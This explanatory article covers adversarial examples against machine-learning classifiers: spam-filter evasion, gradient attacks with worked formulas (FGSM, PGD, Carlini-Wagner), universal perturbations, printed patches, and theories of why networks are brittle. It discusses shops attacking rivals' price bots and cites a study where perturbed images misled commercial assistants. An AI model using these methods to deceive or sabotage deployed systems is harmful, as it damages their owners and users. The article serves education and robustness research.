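# Adversarial examples: why deep networks are brittle, and how businesses use this against bots

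## What an adversarial example is, and where web bots can meet one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, Google's image-recognition network of that year, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern computed from the network itself. The two versions look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

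Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, later reported that he and his colleagues could produce such inputs for every model they had tested, including models much simpler than deep networks. This is a security problem wherever someone gains from a model's mistake, as a spammer does when a filter lets spam through. It also concerns online shops, because programs as well as people read their pages, and some of those programs use such models.

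### Numbers in, percentages out

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and in an ordinary image file each number is a whole number from 0 to 255. GoogLeNet takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score for each of its categories. A last step rescales the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The category with the highest percentage is the classifier's prediction, and that percentage is called its confidence.

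A network's confidence measures how far one category stands out from the others, not whether the answer is right. When Goodfellow and his co-authors gave GoogLeNet the added pattern alone, no category stood out, and the top answer was "nematode", a kind of worm, at 8.2%. But random noise can also produce high confidence, as in a network Goodfellow mentions that classified roughly 70% of noise samples as horses. He calls such inputs "rubbish class examples" because they have no right answer, whereas an adversarial example starts from an input that has one.

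### How small is small

The original image is a list of numbers, *x*. The attacker adds a perturbation, *η*, which is a list of changes, one to each number, so the network receives *x* + *η*. The attacker must keep the size of *η* within a perturbation budget, *ε* (epsilon).

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The maximum norm, ‖*η*‖∞, is the largest change to any single number, so a limit of 8/255 lets every colour value in the picture move by up to eight steps out of 255. The Euclidean norm, ‖*η*‖₂, is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 150,528 numbers moved by one step, nobody would see the change, and its maximum norm would be 1. Its Euclidean norm would be about 388, which is larger than the norm from switching two of the numbers all the way from 0 to 255 (about 361). A maximum-norm limit therefore suits changes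 spread thinly over the whole picture, while a Euclidean limit also leaves room for a few large ones.

The change to the panda image was limited to 0.007 in the maximum norm, on the scale that GoogLeNet uses internally. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this limit to match the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. They reasoned that an image file discards anything finer than one step, so a classifier should give the same answer to two inputs that differ by less than that. But they changed the 32-bit numbers that go into the network, and by Goodfellow's account the change was too small to alter the 8-bit picture in the published paper. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would presumably have erased the perturbation. An attacker on the web can supply only files, so the limit must be at least one whole step, and published attacks often allow several.

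A budget stands in for human judgement, and a sensible value depends on the material. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range, because each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the result easily. For an email, the natural budget is the number of words changed.

### What the attacker wants and knows

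An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer, which is usually harder. The panda attack was untargeted, because the perturbation only pushed the network away from "panda" and the network happened to answer "gibbon". A shop needs only an untargeted attack to make a rival's bot misread a price, but it needs a targeted one to make the bot read £34.99 instead of £24.99. Older security papers use "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or set of inputs. Biggio and Roli (2017) keep that older sense in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, and warn that the two senses can be confused. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the chosen-answer sense in its taxonomy of attacks.

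Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the weights and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test for defenders and black-box attacks as the practical ones, since they need only the interface that every user has.

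Black-box attackers still usually know something about the model they are attacking. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and that anyone who knows its task can guess what its training data looked like. That is often enough to train a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker can inspect. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and hopes that it will also fool the original. A perturbation's tendency to work on more than one model is called transfer, and most attacks on a stranger's bot would have to rely on it.

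Defenders measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. The figure means little unless those attacks include an adaptive one, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

### From spam to photographs

Biggio and Roli trace the study of adversarial examples to work on spam in 2004. Many papers date it to 2014, which they call the primary misconception about the field.

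The spam filters of the time gave each word a weight, positive if the word was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in legitimate mail. They added up the weights in a message and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. A spammer could bring the total down by adding innocent words. The programmer Paul Graham, whose essay *A Plan for Spam* had helped popularise such filters, saw spammers trying this within a year. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that the tricks were not yet working and that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

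The trick's success depended on which words the spammer added. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he presented at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words, and only 0.04% of the altered messages were delivered. In the second, each message carried a hidden remote image that let him see whether the message had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. He considered this method impractical because blocking remote images defeats it.

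Lowd and Meek measured this more precisely in 2005 in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using two kinds of filter trained on half a million labelled Hotmail messages. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers already used them. Words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. Lowd and Meek estimated that adding 150 or fewer of these would get half of the blocked messages past either filter, and that 30 would be enough if the attacker could send test messages and see the verdicts. The filters were strict and also blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

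*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had meanwhile modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a formal game. The spammer takes a penalty for each change to a message and earns a reward if the message gets through. His best move is the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message past the filter, provided that the penalty is smaller than the reward. Changes that would stop his advertisement from selling anything are therefore not worth making. The perturbation budget in later work serves a similar purpose, but it sets a fixed limit on the changes instead of weighing penalty against reward.

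In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used calculus instead of searching for good words. Their method finds the direction in which small changes to the input lower the "malicious" score fastest, takes a step that way and repeats. They tried it on PDF files, with classifiers that counted keywords in each file's internal structure. They only added material, because removing it can corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier, the type that adds up weights as a spam filter does. The attack worked nearly as well with a surrogate trained on only 100 files as with full knowledge of the classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because their scores were so flat in places that the method had no slope to follow. Adding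 a term that drew the malicious file towards legitimate ones often solved this problem. The altered file only had to keep working as malware, so the changes didn't need to be invisible.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), posted on 21 December 2013, showed that changes to a photograph too small to see could alter a deep network's answer, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. The paper also coined the term "adversarial example". NIST credits the researchers behind the PDF and photograph results with finding the gradient method independently. The photograph result drew far more attention, no doubt because image networks were then approaching human scores on standard tests and people could see no change in the picture. The panda example appeared a year after the paper.

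### Inside a price-tracking bot

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues included online shopping in a list of arms races, noting that merchants kept changing their websites so that "shopbots" could not extract the contents. Whether an adversarial example can also prevent this extraction depends on how the bot works.

A shop that wants to know what a rival charges for a kettle can run a scraper, a program that automatically collects data such as prices from web pages. The scraper passes the result to a repricer, a program that sets the shop's own prices. This process has four steps.

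| Step | With fixed rules | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page | The bot requests the page as a browser would | None in the bot itself, though the rival's site may use a model to detect bots |
| Read the price | A rule picks the price out of the page's markup, the code behind the visible page | A text-recognition model reads a rendered image of the page, or a vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text) does |
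| Match the product | The bot compares barcodes or model numbers | A model compares titles, descriptions or photographs |
| Set a price | "Stay 1% below the cheapest rival" | A model that has learned from past sales chooses the price |

Only the entries in the right-hand column are open to an adversarial example. A bot that takes the price from the markup and identifies the product by its barcode doesn't process images, so no perturbation of the kettle's photograph will affect it. The rival can still rearrange the markup, block the bot's requests or serve it a false price. These methods may work very well, but they exploit a brittle rule or the bot's failure to check its data, and they don't depend on neural networks.

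A rival can attack a bot that does use a model to read the page or match the product, but doing so is difficult. The rival controls the input but normally doesn't know which model will receive it, so this is a black-box attack. The perturbation has to keep working after the bot processes the page, for example by shrinking or compressing an image. The model's error also has to affect what the bot does, and a repricer with a sensible minimum price will ignore a kettle that seems to cost £2.49. The rival gets little feedback, although it may learn something by changing a picture and then watching the other shop's price, much as Graham-Cumming did from his hidden images.

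Attacks also run in the other direction, and the term "bot evasion" can confuse the two. Security companies generally use it for a bot that gets past a website's defences, but it could also describe a shop defeating someone else's bot. It is clearer to call the first "detection evasion" and the second "bot evasion". The research term "evasion attack" covers both, because it means any use of adversarial examples against a trained model.

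Even when attackers target a learned model, they may not calculate which changes will fool it. NIST cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

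## Computing the perturbation when the model is known

An attacker who can inspect a model's weights doesn't have to guess which changes will work, as the early spammers did. The weights determine how the output responds to every input number, so finding the perturbation becomes an optimisation problem. Researchers pose it in two ways, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer:

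minimise ‖*η*‖, such that the model labels *x* + *η* as *t* and every value in *x* + *η* is a valid pixel value

Here *t* is the label that the attacker wants. A fixed-budget attack looks for the change that does the most damage within a set limit:

maximise *L*(*x* + *η*, *y*), such that ‖*η*‖∞ ≤ *ε* and every value in *x* + *η* is a valid pixel value

The correct label is *y*, and *L* is the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to *y*. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. An attacker who wants the model to output a particular label *t* lowers the loss for *t* instead of raising the loss for *y*.

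Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a typical deep network, so attackers approximate, usually with the gradient. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's weights rather than the image. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all 150,528 numbers at once, with about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions. The computation needed for an attack is therefore roughly proportional to the number of gradients it uses.

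### The first search: L-BFGS

Szegedy and his co-authors started from the minimum-norm problem in 2013. Its main condition, that the model answer *t*, is either met or not met, so it has no slope to follow. They replaced it with the loss for *t* and minimised a weighted sum:

*c*‖*η*‖ + *L*(*x* + *η*, *t*), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

A larger *c* favours a smaller change over a more confident mistake. The attacker picks a value of *c* and minimises the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. If the model labels the result *t*, the attacker raises *c* to look for a smaller change; otherwise, the attacker lowers *c* to give the loss more weight. Each new value of *c* requires another full optimisation with many gradient calculations, which made the method slow.

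The method worked on every network the team tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of 2012, classified randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" after they were altered by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. The team also compared computed changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Computed changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet accuracy was still 51%.

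### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a formula, which they used to make the panda example:

*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The symbol ∇ₓ*L* stands for the gradient, and "sign" turns each of its numbers into +1 or −1. The attacker computes the gradient once, multiplies its signs by the budget *ε* and adds the result to the image. Every colour value therefore moves by the full *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. This stays within the budget because the maximum norm counts only the largest single change. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it further.

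A linear model shows how such small changes add up. Suppose that a model multiplies each of 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker may move each input by 0.007, as in the panda example. If every change has the same sign as its weight, every product pushes the score upwards, and the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

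In a two-way classifier whose score is the logarithm of the odds, as is usual, shifting the score by 10.5 is enough to go from 99.5% confidence in one answer to 99.5% confidence in the other.

If the attacker picks the signs at random and all the weights have the same size, each input adds or subtracts 0.00007, and most of these contributions cancel out. Variances of independent contributions add, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.027. The classifier's output of 99.5% would typically change by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

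The aligned total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, *n*, while the random total grows only with √*n*. Their ratio is therefore √*n*, which is 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and 388 for the photograph. Weights of unequal size lower the ratio somewhat (to about 310 for the photograph if they follow a bell curve around zero), but it still grows with √*n*. This holds even if the weights get smaller as the number of inputs rises, because smaller weights reduce both totals by the same factor.

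*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports a similar gap for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, which tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial change. An attacker can exploit this gap without full control over the direction of the change. The formula in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) implies that an attacker confined to a random 1% of the available directions needs a change only about ten times larger than the minimum.

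For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.25 to raise such a classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method also worked on deep networks, although they are not linear and researchers disagree about whether linearity explains their weakness. With the same budget, it caused one deep network to misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

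*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured the limits of the single step on Inception v3, a later Google network, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. A budget of 2/255 cut the network's accuracy in half, but increasing the budget to 32/255 made little further difference. Accuracy approached zero only at 128/255, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The gradient gives the slope at the original image, which poorly predicts how the network responds after a long step.

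### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this with steps of 1/255, using ten steps for a budget of 8/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and studied the method in detail under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) Each step is

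*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

The step size is *α*. The projection, Π, moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. If a colour value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a step that would take it from 107 to 109 stops at 108. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, takes a fixed number of steps and can repeat the process from other starting points, keeping the best result.

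An attack that follows the gradient could get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is relatively low. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From these results, the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

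The extra steps matter most against a network trained to resist attack. On one such CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A defender who tried only the faster attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. On an MNIST network, accuracy was 95.6% under one step and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The longer attack needs 2,000 gradients per image instead of one, which is still practical. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD during training, as a defence.

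PGD is still commonly used. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran basic PGD on public image models and found that the altered images also misled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### The smallest change: Carlini-Wagner

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the minimum-norm problem and improved the way the L-BFGS attack had set it up. Their Euclidean version minimises

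‖*η*‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *η*)

where *f*(*x*′) = max(the highest score of any label other than *t* − the score of *t*, −*κ*)

The scores are logits, the raw values that the network then rescales into percentages. When *κ* is zero, *f* is positive while another label scores higher than *t* and reaches zero when *t* catches up. A larger *κ* makes the optimiser continue until *t* leads by that margin, which produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change to the input.

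Using logits solves a problem with the percentages, which hardly respond to small changes in the image when the network is almost certain of the right answer. Carlini and Wagner found that the usual loss was about half a million times steeper near the adversarial example than near the original image. A value of *c* large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on, and the optimiser moved quickly towards any mistake without keeping the change small. The logits changed much more steadily. On MNIST with random targets, the usual loss led to changes about 25% larger than those from the best function tested.

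Carlini and Wagner also removed the need to clip pixel values. The optimiser works on a new variable, *w*, and each pixel is ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. For each *c* tried, the attacker minimises the sum with a standard optimiser called Adam, using a binary search to find the smallest *c* that succeeds. They tried 20 values of *c* with up to 10,000 steps each, for a total of up to 200,000 gradients per image, though a tenth as many steps usually worked nearly as well. Each attack took no more than a few minutes per image.

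The resulting changes are so small that rounding them to whole colour steps can spoil the attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded every pixel before counting an attack as successful, and if rounding weakened it, they adjusted individual pixels to repair it.

The table gives their results for Inception v3 when they measured changes by the maximum norm. Each cell shows the average size of the successful changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

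| Attack | Any wrong answer | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Repeated gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.010 (99%) | 0.030 (98%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.010 (100%) |

A change of 0.004 is one step out of 255, so all three methods could produce some mistake with almost no change. The methods differed only when the attacker wanted a particular answer. Another version of the attack minimised the number of altered pixels. On average, changing 48 of the picture's 89,401 pixels was enough to cause a wrong answer, but producing the least likely answer required changing 5,200.

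The attack also broke defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the logits so large that the computer rounded most gradients to zero, which left those attacks without a gradient to follow. The adversarial examples still existed, and Carlini and Wagner found one for every image they tried.

Later attacks have mostly refined these ideas, and their reported gains are hard to compare. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of model queries. Only a few performed clearly better than the rest. Different implementations of the same attack gave different results, and the researchers found five programming errors in some of them. A model's measured robust accuracy therefore depends on how an attack is implemented as well as which attack is used.

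A more elaborate attack doesn't always succeed more often. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that rates how visible small objects are in CT scans. The fast gradient sign method changed up to 75% of the model's ratings, while Carlini-Wagner changed only about half. The attacks have different goals, since Carlini-Wagner also tries to keep the perturbation small. Carlini-Wagner may also have been poorly suited to the model, which outputs a single number that the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores.

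### One perturbation for many images

All four methods compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation, *v*, that would change a network's answer on most images:

‖*v*‖ ≤ *ξ*, and the model's label for *x* + *v* differs from its label for *x* on at least a share 1 − *δ* of images

The perturbation *v* can be no larger than *ξ*, and *δ* is the share of failures that the attacker will accept. The algorithm starts with *v* = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. If adding *v* to an image already changes its label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest addition to *v* that would change the label, updates *v*, and projects the result back within the limit *ξ*. It goes through the set repeatedly until *v* fails on no more than a share *δ* of the images.

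The researchers used 10,000 sample images to compute one perturbation for each of six leading networks of the time, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. When added to 50,000 new photographs, the perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than the 1,000 categories GoogLeNet distinguished, still changed more than 30% of that network's answers. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the answers from each of the other five networks.

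Such a perturbation takes little computation to use, because after the initial calculation the attacker only has to add it to each new picture. However, the attack was untargeted, and the network assigned most of the altered images to a few "dominant" categories that the researchers had not chosen.

### Surviving a printer or a compressor

A picture rarely reaches a model exactly as the attacker saved it. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing altered images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and giving the photographs to Inception v3. The fast gradient sign method, the least precise attack, held up best. With a budget of 16/255, the network correctly classified 36% of the images altered by this method, both before and after printing. A repeated-step attack aimed at the least likely category reduced accuracy to 1% on the original files, but accuracy rose to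 60% after printing, compared with 71% for photographs of the unaltered images. Small, closely coordinated changes are more effective on the exact file but are more easily lost when the image is printed and photographed.

The same was true of software edits. Adjusting brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful examples made by the fast and basic repeated-step methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which websites routinely apply to pictures, could undo 80% to 90% of those made by repeated-step methods.

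Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the expected distortions part of the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image *x*′ that works on average over a whole range of distortions, *g*:

maximise the average over *g* of [log *P*(*t* | *g*(*x*′)) − *λ* · distance(*g*(*x*′), *g*(*x*))]

*P* is the probability that the model gives to the target label, and *λ* sets how heavily visible differences count. At each step, the attacker applies a random batch of distortions, such as rotation, resizing or added noise, to the current image. The attacker then computes the gradient through both the distortions and the network, and adjusts the image in the direction that helps on average across the batch. Because of this averaging, a change that works only at one exact size or angle contributes little.

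Across 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random distortions, the classifier gave the altered pictures the chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. Athalye and colleagues then included 3D rendering among the distortions and 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball. In 100 photographs from different angles, Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle 82 times and as a turtle twice. It classified the baseball as an espresso 59 times. A perturbation that has to work under a wider range of distortions generally needs to be larger and more visible.

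The method needs a gradient through every distortion, but some distortions don't have a useful one. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and nobody has an exact formula for a particular printer and camera. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) got around this by printing the current image at every step, photographing it and measuring the loss on the photograph. They then computed the gradient as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. The resulting gradient is inexact, but PGD uses only its signs, and brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph.

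They tried this on six images with ResNet-50, a widely used image network that classified five of them correctly before the attack. Ordinary PGD with a budget of 4/255 fooled the network on all six files, but it got three right again after they were printed. With the printer in the loop, the network got none of the printed images right. Six images are too few for a reliable success rate, and the experiment took 113 printouts. Compression should be much easier to handle this way, since an attacker can run a JPEG encoder thousands of times on an ordinary computer. Attackers had already used the same shortcut against defences that filter images in software.

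### Visible patches

An attacker who doesn't mind people noticing the change can drop the small budget altogether. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that makes a classifier give a chosen answer in almost any scene. They combined the two previous ideas by averaging over many images as well as over positions, sizes and rotations:

maximise the average over images, positions and transformations of log *P*(*t* | the image with patch *p* pasted in)

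Only the pixels inside the patch change, but they can take any valid value. In the researchers' demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the patch on the table as a printed sticker, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the patch on five networks at once, including VGG16. The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size, and it kept much of its effect when they disguised it as a tie-dyed peace sign. A phone app that they had not used in the optimisation was harder to fool, and the patch had to fill a large part of the picture.

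Brown and colleagues believed that the patch exploits the need to choose one label for the whole image. The network learns to find the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) similarly argues that, to some extent, the attack simply adds a very strong "toaster" to the scene, which overrides everything else. A detector that labels each object separately could report both a toaster and a banana, so an attacker who wants to hide the banana needs a different objective. The same paper criticises DPatch, an earlier patch for detectors, because its colours went outside the range an image can contain, so nobody could print it.

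Some later designs target shops. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a universal patch against automatic check-outs, which use cameras to identify goods.

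## Why a small change flips the answer

Researchers still disagree about why tiny computed changes can make a network give the wrong answer. A good explanation has to account for why random noise of the same size does so little harm, why changes computed for one network can also work on others, and why training a network against attacks only partly protects it.

### Many small effects that add up

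Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are so close to linear that thousands of tiny changes add up, as in the worked example in the last section. Researchers had earlier speculated that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Engineers choose nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train. The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Older units have an S-shaped curve that can flatten out, but engineers tune networks to keep them in the steep, almost straight middle.

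The one-step attack relies on linearity, so its success supports this view. Training with random noise also failed, as one would expect from the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues added noise as large as the attack to the training digits, but the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about as many as a network trained normally. Random noise mostly cancels out, so it seldom moves an input far in the harmful direction during training.

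But a linear model with many inputs isn't always fragile. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task with images of 3,072 numbers that are either all black (−1) or all white (+1), plus noise of up to 0.1. A linear classifier that adds up the numbers tolerates a change of up to 0.9 in every number, because the difference between black and white adds up over the inputs just as the perturbation does. A linear model is fragile only when it relies on differences between categories that are smaller than the changes the attacker can make. Linearity doesn't explain why trained networks rely on such small differences.

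Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the linear approximation of deep networks fails for some adversarial examples, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two categories tie. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that this boundary can separate the training images correctly and still pass very close to them.

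Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and every input in one category is (1, 0) while every input in the other is (−1, 0). The natural classifier uses only the sign of the first number, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from each category. Another classifier adds ten times the second number to the first and uses the sign of the total. It is also right on all the data, because the second number is always zero there. But its boundary is only about 0.1 from each category, so an attacker can cross it by changing the second number slightly. Photographs also vary very little in many directions, so the training data barely constrain the boundary in those directions.

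Ilyas and colleagues report that Tanay and Griffin saw this as a form of overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training sample. Nakkiran showed experimentally that overfitting can cause the problem, though his task, with black and white images, was far simpler than classifying photographs. He gave 10% of the 10,000 training images the wrong label and trained ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, it was robust.

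In the experiment described below, Ilyas and colleagues found that a perturbation that changes a network's answer from "cat" to "dog" can contain features typical of dogs. Overfitting is therefore not the whole explanation. If it were, the perturbation would exploit only an accident of that one network.

### Distances in many dimensions

Justin Gilmer and colleagues, and several other groups, proposed in 2018 that networks are brittle because their inputs have so many dimensions. Suppose that inputs were spread evenly over the surface of a ball of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, and that a classifier was wrong on just 1% of that surface. Whatever the shape of the wrong region, at least half of all points would lie within about 0.006 of it, although two random points are typically 1.4 apart. This happens because, in so many dimensions, nearly the whole surface lies close to any equator. For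 data like these, a classifier can be robust only if it makes almost no mistakes.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a ball. Ilyas and colleagues also object that geometry alone can't rule out robust classifiers, because researchers have trained reasonably robust ones on standard image sets.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tests the idea by varying image resolution. Real images violate the assumptions of the impossibility theorems, because each category occupies a small, concentrated part of the space. Even so, larger images needed smaller changes. On one image set, the average squared change per value needed for any wrong answer fell by a factor of 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. Targeted attacks needed a squared change 3.8 times as large as untargeted ones did at the lowest resolution, and 2.3 times as large at the highest.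 Dimension therefore matters in practice, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause is the geometry, the structure of real images or the networks.

### Patterns that predict the category but that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many perturbations change real evidence about the category, of a kind that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

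average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

It is also robust if it still agrees after the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

average of [the minimum over *η* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *η*)] > 0

In *Malevolent Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ilyas gives a dog's floppy ear as an example of a robust feature, since small pixel changes can't remove it. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of dogs can also help a network recognize them, even if it isn't robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so the network will use both features.

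To test whether such non-robust features exist, the team built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training image a new target category, chosen either at random or by taking the next category on the list, so that every cat became "deer".
3. They altered the image with 100 steps of PGD to make the network give the target label. The Euclidean budget was 0.5, or about two steps out of 255 for each colour value if spread evenly.
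4. They stored the altered image under the target label. To a person, it was still a cat, now labelled "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine groups of animals. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

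| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next category as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a network that learned only what people see would call every cat a deer and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned to recognize deer from perturbations added to pictures of cats. As a check, the team computed the perturbations on a network trained to resist attack, whose answers they could hardly change. Accuracy then fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with next-category labels.

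A second experiment removed the non-robust features instead. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network's last internal layer responded almost as it did to the original. The new images kept the features that the robust network used, but their other features were no longer connected with the label. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy, and 48.2% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.25. The same training on the original images gave 4.5% robust accuracy. When the researchers rebuilt the images using an ordinary network instead of the robust one, robust accuracy was 0.8%. Since only the training data differed, the data must be part of the cause of the brittleness.

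The account also explains transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same faint patterns, so a change to those patterns misleads all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the next-category images made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned most from these images, though this is a correlation among only five designs.

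### What the replies added

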